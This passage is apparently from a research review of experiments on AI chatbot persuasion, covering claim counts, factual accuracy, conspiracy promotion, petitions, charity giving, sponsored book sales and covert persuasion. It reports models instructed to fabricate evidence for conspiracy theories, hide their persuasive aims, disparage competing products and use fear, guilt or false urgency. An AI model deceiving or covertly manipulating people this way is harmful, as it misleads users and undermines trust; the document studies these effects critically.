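| AI | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Humans | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The AI was still 1.5 percentage points more persuasive than the humans (0.5 to 2.4). Its effect doesn't seem to have faded faster than theirs, which counts slightly against the idea that its advantage came from a cue.

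The evidence is weak because so little of either effect was left. If the humans had also kept 14 percent of their effect, about 1.0 pp would have remained, which is well inside their interval. The results therefore don't show that a larger share of the AI's effect lasted. It is also hard to argue that people had thought deeply about the AI's claims when about six sevenths of its effect disappeared. A follow-up comparing the throttled and unrestricted AI would be more informative, because both used the same prompt.

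### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the three explanations with single written messages, which prevent curious people from drawing out more claims. Participants would first explain their main objection to a policy. A computer would then randomly assign them to one of four messages of equal length. For the resident who is worried about her commute, the messages might look like this:

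| Message | Accumulation predicts | Matching predicts | Cue of strength predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 relevant claims, none about commuting | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
| 5 relevant claims, one of them about commuting | About the same | More persuasion | About the same |
| 15 relevant claims, none about commuting | More persuasion | About the same | More persuasion |
| 5 relevant claims and 10 irrelevant ones, none about commuting | About the same | About the same | More persuasion |

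The irrelevant claims would be facts about the subject that give no reason to support the plan, such as who designed the road signs. If they persuade people, it is because they make the list longer.

The predictions are less clear-cut in practice. People may have several objections, so a longer list of facts could still address one they didn't mention. To limit this, researchers could ask people for all their objections and check that messages meant to address none of them don't do so by accident. Irrelevant facts may also annoy readers enough to hide any effect of the number of facts. Asking people afterwards how strong the evidence seemed, and testing which claims they remember, would help to detect that effect. Someone who thinks the evidence is overwhelming but can recall only two facts has probably responded to the length of the list.

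With the earlier formula, detecting a difference of 2 pp would require

n = 2 × 2.80² × 16² / 2² ≈ 1,000 people per message,

or about 4,000 in total. That is fewer than the number of conversations the unrestricted AI alone had in the first two experiments.

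## Testing whether the information has to be true

All three explanations for why making more claims persuades people would still hold if the claims were invented. The usual count of claims includes false ones, so even proof that information persuades would not show that people learn anything from these conversations.

### How accurate the chatbots were

In the British political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found an average accuracy of 77 out of 100 and rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The share was about 40 percent for the smallest Qwen model and 89 percent for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the third experiment.

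In that experiment, the information prompt made every model less accurate. The table compares it with the other seven prompts. The numbers of accurate and inaccurate claims are rough, because they come from multiplying each model's average share of accurate claims by its average number of claims.

| Model | Share accurate, other prompts → information prompt | Accurate claims per conversation | Inaccurate claims per conversation | Persuasive effect |
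|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 90% → 84% | 2.6 → 9.2 | 0.3 → 1.7 | 8.5 → 10.4 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% → 72% | 6.8 → 16.1 | 1.5 → 6.2 | 10.5 → 15.5 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 78% → 62% | 7.4 → 17.3 | 2.0 → 10.5 | 11.8 → 15.4 pp |
| Grok-3 | 73% → 45% | 9.5 → 15.8 | 3.5 → 19.4 | 9.0 → 11.8 pp |

People who got the information prompt therefore received more true statements and more false ones. With that prompt, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 both made about 16 accurate claims per conversation. Grok-3 made 13 more inaccurate claims than GPT-4.5 but was 3.7 percentage points less persuasive. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a clean test, but we see no sign that the extra inaccurate claims made Grok-3 more persuasive.

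Other changes that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. On the open-source models, the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 pp. The share was also 12.5 pp lower for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the less persuasive August 2024 version. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 pp and contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0 percent were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent in the average condition. (The 2025 preprint gives 29.7 percent.)

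But more persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among the open-source models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in computing power raised both persuasiveness and the share of accurate claims, the latter by about 5 percentage points. In the third experiment, the reward model made commercial models slightly more persuasive with no detectable loss of accuracy. Whether accuracy falls seems to depend on how a model becomes more persuasive. A bigger model may have learned more facts, while a prompt that demands facts the person hasn't heard pushes the same model to use ones it is less likely to get right.

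These were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones aren't reliably more accurate. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

Accuracy can also depend on which side a model is arguing for. In the election experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Reporting a single accuracy figure for a model can hide such differences.

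### Testing whether false claims cause the persuasion

The most persuasive conditions were often the least accurate. This may be because false claims are especially persuasive, since a model that can make things up can always supply a fact that fits its argument exactly. Or the false claims may be a by-product of having to produce more facts, which leads the model to make more mistakes.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the information has to be true in their second experiment. They gave some people a version of Llama 3.1 405B whose information prompt included an instruction to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 pp smaller than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could easily be due to chance (interval from 1.74 pp smaller to 0.28 pp larger, p = .157).

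This is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, because the instruction to fabricate hardly changed what the model wrote. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 pp, from about 25 to 27 percent, which is an extra quarter of a claim in a conversation with ten claims. Even if each invented claim had persuaded people by a full percentage point more than a true one, the gain would have been only 0.25 pp, which the interval doesn't rule out.

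The researchers also compared all the conditions in each experiment, relating the average persuasive effect to the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones:

effect = a + b × all claims + c × inaccurate claims.

Holding the total fixed, an additional inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim, so c measures the effect of swapping a true claim for a false one. Since the total is the sum of accurate and inaccurate claims, the same equation can be written as

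effect = a + b × accurate claims + (b + c) × inaccurate claims.

| Conversations | Each accurate claim (b) | Swapping an accurate claim for an inaccurate one (c) | Each inaccurate claim (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | 1.21 pp | −3.45 pp | −2.24 pp |
| First experiment, second conversation | 0.43 pp | −0.20 pp | 0.23 pp |
| Second experiment | 0.49 pp | −0.35 pp | 0.14 pp |
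| Third experiment | 0.31 pp | −0.30 pp | 0.01 pp |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a benefit from inaccurate claims after adjusting for the total number of claims. Taken literally, their estimates also show that true claims persuade more than false ones in every row, and that false claims add almost nothing in the third experiment.

Taking these estimates literally would be a mistake, though. The first row implies that a false statement about rail fares reduces support by more than 2 points, which is surely too much. The first conversations included very small models that made many errors and also argued badly, so the estimated effect of inaccurate claims includes the effect of everything else those models did poorly. The second conversations all used GPT-4o, which removes this problem, but c there could be anywhere from −4.07 to 3.66.

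### Whether people notice

In the study of expert persuaders, accurate claims alone explained 75 percent of the variation in persuasion, while all claims together explained 89 percent. We would expect the opposite if people could recognise false claims, because claims that had no effect would add noise and make the prediction worse.

The comparison involves only 13 groups, and the accuracy scores contain errors that the total doesn't, so part of the gap may be an artefact. But participants' judgements suggest the same thing. They could barely detect falsehood, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 would mean they couldn't detect it at all.

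People do no better when there is a definite right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In some versions the AI adviser argued for the right answer in each of the first four discussions, and in others it argued for the wrong one. The researchers used the fifth discussion to see how much people still relied on the adviser.

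When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, the adviser with the good record persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the one with the bad record 21 percent. Without that feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues treat the two advisers as equally persuasive. Hearing four wrong answers in a row had not made people more suspicious. Arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when people were already very confident in their answer.

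The questions were deliberately hard. In a pretest, students got 47 percent of them right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants knew little that would help them check the adviser's claims. They would presumably do better on familiar subjects. But someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy is in much the same position, except that nobody gives her the correct answer afterwards.

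### Arguing for conspiracy theories

The clearest test of whether truth matters is to have an AI argue for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did this with 3,996 Americans. (An earlier version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered the first three.) Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each was then randomly assigned to a model that argued for or against the theory.

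The researchers chose uncertain people because believers and sceptics differ in many ways. If they had tested arguments for a theory on sceptics and arguments against it on believers, they could not have separated the effect of the argument from the effect of the audience. They also fact-checked the theories and found that 91 percent were false and 2 percent were true.

In the first, second and fourth experiments, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. The first used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told standard GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models that had their normal safeguards in place.

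| Experiment and model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
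| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The false-claim figures are not comparable with the British ones, because Costello and colleagues counted a claim as false only if it scored below 40, while the British cut-off was 50. The models were also allowed to lie, so the figures measure how readily these models invented evidence rather than how accurate they normally are.

When GPT-4o could invent evidence, it raised belief in a theory when arguing for it about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. People also preferred the model that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than those of the model arguing against the theory (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said it gave them more new information.

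In the first experiment, large shifts toward the truth were more common than large shifts away from it, which the averages don't show. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16 percent moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory tended to make many people believe it slightly more, while arguments against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

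### What the accuracy rule did

Requiring accurate arguments cut the increase in belief by about 7.3 points, or roughly 60 percent, and hardly affected the model's ability to argue against the theories. The number of claims can't explain the smaller increase. Averaged across arguments for and against the theories, the model made 12.6 checkable claims about the theory per conversation without the accuracy requirement and 12.0 with it. At the British rate of 0.30 points per claim, making 0.6 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 0.2 points.

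Some of the drop came from the model not doing what the researchers asked. In 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it had started to lay out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model kept 64 percent of its effect from the second experiment, or

0.64 × 11.9 ≈ 7.6 points.

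So about 4.3 points of the 7.3-point drop occurred even when the model tried to persuade, and the other 3 came from the conversations in which it didn't. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but by this rough calculation, the weaker case it made when it did try mattered at least as much.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the accuracy rule. They recruited the third sample separately, its participants were 48 years old on average rather than 59, and the researchers label all its results exploratory. Second, the conversations in which the model complied are a selected group, because complying was probably easier when a theory had some real evidence behind it.

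The rule may also have changed more than the accuracy of the claims. In the quarter of the second experiment's promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, compared with only 5.1 in the corresponding quarter of the third. If accuracy alone explained the drop, these figures should be closer. A model told to be truthful may add caveats or admit that the evidence is circumstantial, which would weaken its case without changing any claim's accuracy score.

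GPT-5.2 behaved almost as if it already had such a rule. In the fourth experiment, when the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of cases and refused in another 15.6 percent. Only 3.6 percent of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. The other three models usually complied, so safeguards don't automatically produce this behavior.

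### Corrections and sharing

After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told people that the AI had probably given them false information, and a second AI rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. The second experiment had a similar result. These results are encouraging, but people outside an experiment rarely get a correction that comes immediately, covers every false claim and includes an admission of deception.

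Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Conversations against a theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations in favour raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points for any of the four models. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately find plausible, although nobody in the experiment posted anything.

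### When a ban on lying would matter

The British fabrication test found no benefit from lying, while the accuracy rule removed most of GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories. These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish how people respond to a false claim from how much more persuasive a chatbot becomes when it is allowed to make one.

People can rarely tell a false claim from a true one, so a false claim may persuade them just as much. But permission to lie is useful only to a chatbot that is short of true claims. A chatbot can argue for the lower speed limit by citing injuries, noise and stopping distances, or against it by citing journey times and the cost of signs, and inventing more facts would add little to either case. But if it has to convince the resident that a camera manufacturer secretly bribed the council, and there was no bribe, it has very little evidence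 to cite unless it makes some up.

On this account, accuracy matters little to persuasion on most policy questions but a great deal when the position being argued is false. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. The fabrication arm changed the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points, while the accuracy rule changed the share of false claims by 17 points. The British test might therefore also have found an effect if its model had made more false claims.

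A better test would use both kinds of topic in one experiment and randomly assign the model either to use only accurate claims or to invent evidence freely. The result of interest is whether the accuracy rule costs more persuasion for false theories than for policies. That compares two differences, each with its own sampling error, so it needs twice as many people per group as an ordinary comparison. With a standard deviation of 21 points, as in the debunking experiment, detecting a gap of 4 points would require

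n = 4 × 2.80² × 21² / 4² ≈ 860 people in each of four groups.

The researchers would also have to check that the instruction changed the share of false claims substantially on both kinds of topic.

### True claims that mislead

Even with the accuracy rule, GPT-4o raised belief in theories that were mostly false. Some of this increase came from the 5.9 percent of its claims that were false, but a chatbot can also create a false impression with true statements, which Costello and colleagues call *paltering*.

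Suppose serious injuries in the next town really fell from 41 to 29 after it lowered its speed limit. The chatbot doesn't mention that a bypass opened the same year, or that three other towns lowered their limits and saw no change. Every claim it makes would score 100 for accuracy, but the resident would still be misled about what the evidence shows.

Costello and colleagues distinguish between the *local* truth of each claim and the *global* truth of the conclusion. The fact-checking methods in these studies measure only local truth. The distinction also matters for the policy experiments, because every chatbot in them argued for one side. The 81 percent accuracy figure doesn't measure whether people ended up with a fair picture of the issue.

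Researchers could measure that directly by asking factual questions whose answers depend on the whole body of evidence. For example, they could ask the resident before and after the conversation how much injuries typically fall when towns lower their limits, and compare both answers with the best available estimate. If her answer moves away from that estimate, the chatbot has misled her, even if each of its claims was accurate, whereas a chatbot that persuaded her while moving her answer closer to the estimate would have taught her something.

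### Whether this counts as rational persuasion

In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle (2025) describes the democratic ideal as the "unforced force of the better argument" and points out that this ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. A conversation with one-sided and partly false claims doesn't meet that condition, even if it contains no flattery, stories or emotional appeals.

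It is often reasonable to believe claims without checking them, as people in these experiments did. Nobody can verify most of what they know about injuries, taxes or vaccines, and a source that is right four times out of five deserves some trust. Jones and colleagues' results support this view, since people responded sensibly to the information they had, relying far less on a bad adviser once they could see how often it was wrong.

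But that defence applies only to the listener. The British chatbots had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone, and a listener who doesn't know she is hearing an advocate has less reason to allow for the facts it leaves out. A chatbot that invents its evidence also fails to meet the usual definition of rational persuasion, which requires trustworthy evidence, even if the person it deceives reasons well. It makes sense to judge the listener and the chatbot separately, because a person can have good reasons for changing her mind while the chatbot is manipulating her.

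## Testing actions, purchases and everyday use

Most of the experiments so far measured opinions or beliefs on a scale. Campaigns, charities and shops usually want people to do something, such as sign a petition, donate or buy a product. The prompt that changes opinions most may not be the one that gets the most people to act.

One reason is that some people may change their opinions while others change their actions. Suppose half the residents of a town oppose the lower speed limit, and the other half support it but haven't signed the petition. Facts about injuries can soften the opponents' views, but few of them will become supportive enough to sign. The supporters' opinions are already near the top of the scale, but many of them might sign if a chatbot got them to decide when to do it. The numbers below are invented.

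| Prompt | Rise in support: opponents, supporters | Average | Rise in signing: opponents, supporters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the speed limit | 10 points, 0 points | 5 points | 2 pp, 20 pp | 11 pp |
| Help with planning when to sign | 2 points, 0 points | 1 point | 2 pp, 36 pp | 19 pp |

A researcher who measured only support would conclude that facts work five times as well as planning. One who counted signatures would prefer planning.

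### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, released in April 2026, reports two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. Each person rated a real petition on a subject such as voting reform, facial recognition or child poverty, and then talked to a model for about seven minutes. The model was instructed to get the person to sign without revealing that aim, except in the control group, where the conversation was about a neutral subject such as recycling.

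To sign the petition, people had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and submit the form. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points (pp) in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second. In the first experiment, people who had talked about the petition also gave the organization 8 pence more of their study bonus on average. When they could switch a donation to another charity, they were 11.3 pp more likely to leave it with the organization. They also clicked a button slightly more often to raise money for it, but that effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

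The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people each. The examples show how a chatbot might use them for a speed-limit petition.

| Strategy | What the chatbot might do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the seven below | +23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions | Settle with the resident when and where she will sign | +21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation | Get her to agree that streets should be safe, then that she would sign, then to promise | +20.6 pp |
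| Emotional activation | Describe an injured child and how unjust the injury was | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Identity labelling | Call her a person who acts on her values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Anticipated regret | Ask how she would feel if she did nothing and someone died | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
| Impact efficacy | Show how few signatures it took to sway another council | Between 16.2 and 20.6 pp |
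| Issue information | Give injury figures and expert findings | +16.2 pp |

Issue information was the least effective strategy for getting people to sign the petition, although it was among the best for changing their opinions of it. The differences in signing between strategies were modest, though larger than chance would easily produce (p = .002). The worst strategy had 68 percent of the effect of the best. Effects on support for the petition varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

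In the first experiment, the issue information prompt raised signing by about 12 percentage points, close to the 13 points for prompts randomly chosen from a pool of 200. Its effect on support was much larger than theirs, at 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.07. The information prompt therefore lost its advantage in both experiments when the outcome was a signature, but only in the second did it appear to do worse than the alternatives.

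Even that result concerns only facts about the issue. The impact-efficacy strategy also supplies facts, but about what a signature achieves, and the combined strategy could use both kinds. A supporter who already knows that speeding injures children may still doubt that her signature matters.

The experiments also can't show how much of the effect came from any strategy. Every persuasive prompt included an instruction to get a signature, while the control conversations never mentioned the petition. Some people may have signed simply because a chatbot told them about the petition and asked them to sign. A chatbot that did only those two things would be a useful extra control.

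### Weighing the missing correlation

The researchers also found almost no relationship between how much a condition changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of prompt) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

Thousands of people took part, but a correlation across conditions has only as many data points as there are conditions. A standard approximation gives its uncertainty. It converts the correlation r to

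z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n conditions, and then converts the ends of the interval back. The intervals below come from this formula and are not in the paper.

| Correlation between | First experiment, 15 conditions | Second experiment, 8 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
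| Feeling of having learned and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Feeling of having learned and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

Both experiments are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5 between the effects on support and signing. Sampling error also pulls the estimated correlations towards zero. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so its signing rate had a standard error of up to 2.4 pp. Researchers can't assume from these results that a prompt's effect on opinions predicts its effect on actions, but the two may still be related.

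The results for learning are stronger. How much people felt they had learned predicted the effect on support but not on signing, and in the first experiment the intervals for support and signing don't overlap. But if being persuaded makes people say they learned more, that would inflate the correlation with support in particular.

The researchers' explanation is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition strongly, while signing rose mostly among those who did, much as in the invented example at the start of this section. Political scientists similarly distinguish persuading opponents from mobilizing supporters. The analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the pattern didn't arise just because supporters' opinions had no room left to rise on the scale. The pattern would explain why issue facts lose their advantage, since supporters don't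 need convincing.

### Raising money for charity

Hackenburg and colleagues tested another action, donating to charity, in the last experiment of their study of expert persuaders. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

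The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 pp of the bonus (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 pp higher after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

The experiment tested no strategy besides information, so this apparent success may not be due to information. An AI instructed to tell stories might have raised just as much. Claude also differs from a canvasser in how fast it writes and how much it knows, whatever its prompt. It received higher ratings on every strategy in the questionnaire, which suggests that participants may have been responding to much more than its facts about donations. In the petition experiment, facts about impact were not among the three most effective strategies for getting people to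 sign. To isolate the effect of facts on giving, researchers would have to assign the same model to several strategies, including one that supplied no facts.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 to divide. The AI's lead over the canvassers was now 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0), and neither had a detectable effect compared with the neutral conversation. The lack of a detectable lasting effect matters less to a charity, which keeps the first donation, than it would to a political campaign that needs changed opinions to last until election day.

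### Selling books

When people are shopping, a chatbot can also talk down the alternatives. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A computer randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better on average than the rest. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five models.

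| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

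Chance would produce 20 percent. A chatbot that only listed the sponsored books first did little better than the search engine, so the large effects came from what the chatbot wrote. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups.

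Salvi and colleagues then looked for 11 strategies in the transcripts. The openly persuasive chatbot gave nearly every sponsored book glowing praise, and it linked them to the shopper's tastes far more often than it did the other books. It also added warnings about the other books, or described them so flatly that they sounded dull. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

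The strongest predictors of choosing a sponsored book were the warnings about other books (20.9 percentage points, interval 10.9 to 31.0) and the flat descriptions (18.9 points, 7.7 to 30.0), followed by personalization (11.8 points). Glowing praise didn't predict choices, perhaps because the chatbots used it almost everywhere, which left little variation to analyse.

The chatbots chose these strategies themselves, so the estimates have the same weakness as the mediation analyses of claim counts. The researchers randomized open and covert persuasion, but the weakness also applies to the estimate that the strategies accounted for 11.8 points of the 20.5-point difference between those two groups.

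If the estimates are right, technique mattered a great deal, but it worked partly by controlling information. The chatbot told shoppers more about the sponsored book and less about competing books, much like the chatbot that cites the one town where injuries fell and leaves out the three where nothing changed. A count of claims in favour of the sponsored book would not include these omissions.

Personalization also looks more useful here than in the policy experiments, where it added 0.43 pp. People reasonably choose novels by taste, so linking a book to the shopper's interests may supply the most relevant information. However, nobody has shown this by randomly withholding those interests from a shopping chatbot.

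### Manipulative pressure in policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to randomizing technique. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting the person to put more money into a risky fund. They told one version of the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, and told the other not to deceive or invent information. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI.

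In the policy conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with at least one such cue from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. The researchers compared four outcomes in each subject area. Two measured whether people became surer of a view they already leaned towards and whether they switched sides. The other two measured whether people acted, either by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, or by giving up part of their bonus for a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. The organizations and products were fictitious, but participants believed they were real.

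| Subject | What the instruction to manipulate added |
|---|---|
| Public policy | No detectable difference in beliefs or actions |
| Finance | More people became surer of their view, but no detectable difference in switching sides or in actions |
| Health | More people switched sides, but no detectable difference in actions |

Manipulation made the AI better at changing some beliefs but had no detectable effect on any of the six measures of action. In policy and finance, both versions of the AI outperformed the cards on several outcomes, so conversation mattered there even when manipulation did not. In health, the version without manipulation was less likely than the cards to make people surer of their view. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less helpful on health.

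The cues also didn't consistently predict success. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while disparaging a group of people or making participants doubt their surroundings was associated with more belief change. These are correlations across conversations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested. A model may also use guilt mainly when someone is resisting.

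In the manipulation experiment, tripling the number of replies with manipulative cues did little to increase the AI's influence. This fits the conspiracy experiments, which found no detectable difference when the AI gave the facts without trying to persuade. The manipulation experiment doesn't compare manipulation with information directly, though, because both versions of the AI could argue with facts and nobody counted the claims each made.

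### What chatbots do without instructions

All these chatbots had instructions to influence people. *Spontaneous Persuasion* examined what models write without such instructions. Its researchers took questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations, and had models play both the user and the chatbot in 6,000 conversations. For comparison, they instructed some of the chatbots to persuade.

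Without such instructions, the chatbots relied mainly on logic. Their choice of strategy depended little on the users' style of reply, but it did vary with the subject. In conversations about mental health, encouragement was the most common strategy, appearing in 53 percent of turns compared with 20 percent overall. Logic appeared in 23 percent of the 372 popular Reddit comments that the researchers used for comparison, a third of the chatbots' rate.

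When instructed to persuade, the chatbots used even more logic and used framing much more often. They prompted users to reflect in only 3.7 percent of turns, a drop of 17.6 percentage points. The persuasion experiments therefore test a pushier version of a style that chatbots already have.

The audit used simulated users and measured no beliefs, so it can't show how much everyday conversations change people's views.

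### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured this for one topic. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot much like ChatGPT for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, a computer assigned 1,422 of them to a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. At most once per conversation, this version could add a sentence or two of argument when the user gave it an opening, such as a question about jobs.

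The others kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them were due to have a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a standard persuasion experiment.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
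| Change in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The 21 pp figure is based on how many people switched between supporting and not supporting the payment, so it isn't comparable with the British effects, which are on a scale from 0 to 100. Converted to that scale, the average attitude change was about 12 pp for the open conversation and about 1 pp for the covert argument. The open conversation was about as persuasive as those in the British experiments, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

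Velez and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people have to receive an argument and then accept it. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never saw a mention. Five weeks in, only a third had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the site for everyone.

The experiment allows a rough estimate of how much missing exposure mattered. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who received its argument by 51 pp. If the assignment affected only those people, the effect on them was

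0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The people who never received the covert argument therefore halved its average effect, but even among those who did receive it, the argument was only about a fifth as persuasive as the open conversation. One likely reason is that the covert conversations said less about basic income. In a typical one that mentioned it, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert sentences also appeared in answers to other questions, so people had less reason to think about them.

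Timing probably explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while the covert argument could have come weeks before the measurement. Among people whose conversations had included an opening for the argument in the last day, the estimated effect on those who received it was 0.14 standard deviations, although these people may differ from the rest. In the British experiments, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.4). The researchers cancelled the follow-up survey that would have measured how much it faded.

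A pilot test with the same participants suggests that the covert approach can change attitudes when the topic is certain to come up. The researchers paid the participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The favourable version changed attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

A company could make its chatbot raise politics more often, but its users might object. Even though the covert chatbot rarely brought up politics, people who used it were slightly more likely to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

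### What paid attention hides

In a typical persuasion experiment, the researchers choose the topic, pay people to discuss it and measure the effect minutes later. To estimate the effect on a whole population, a reader has to multiply three quantities:

population effect = share of people who have the conversation × effect of the conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

Suppose 5 percent of voters have a conversation that raises their support for a candidate by an average of 10 percentage points, and 40 percent of that effect remains on election day. Average support among all voters then rises by 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points. The 5 percent is invented and could be far too high. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections or voting came up in 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. People who raise politics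 with a chatbot are also likely to be the most politically engaged, and such people's views are usually the hardest to change.

Paid attention could distort the comparison between information and technique as well. The information prompt had an effect of 10.60 pp in the British experiments, and the storytelling prompt had about 8.3 pp. Participants in both groups had a reason to keep reading. Outside an experiment, a chatbot that sends long, fact-heavy replies may lose people whom a story would have held. Storytelling would catch up if it kept

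10.60 / 8.3 ≈ 1.28

times as many people in the conversation, or 28 percent more. The elaboration likelihood model also predicts a smaller advantage for facts when people pay less attention.

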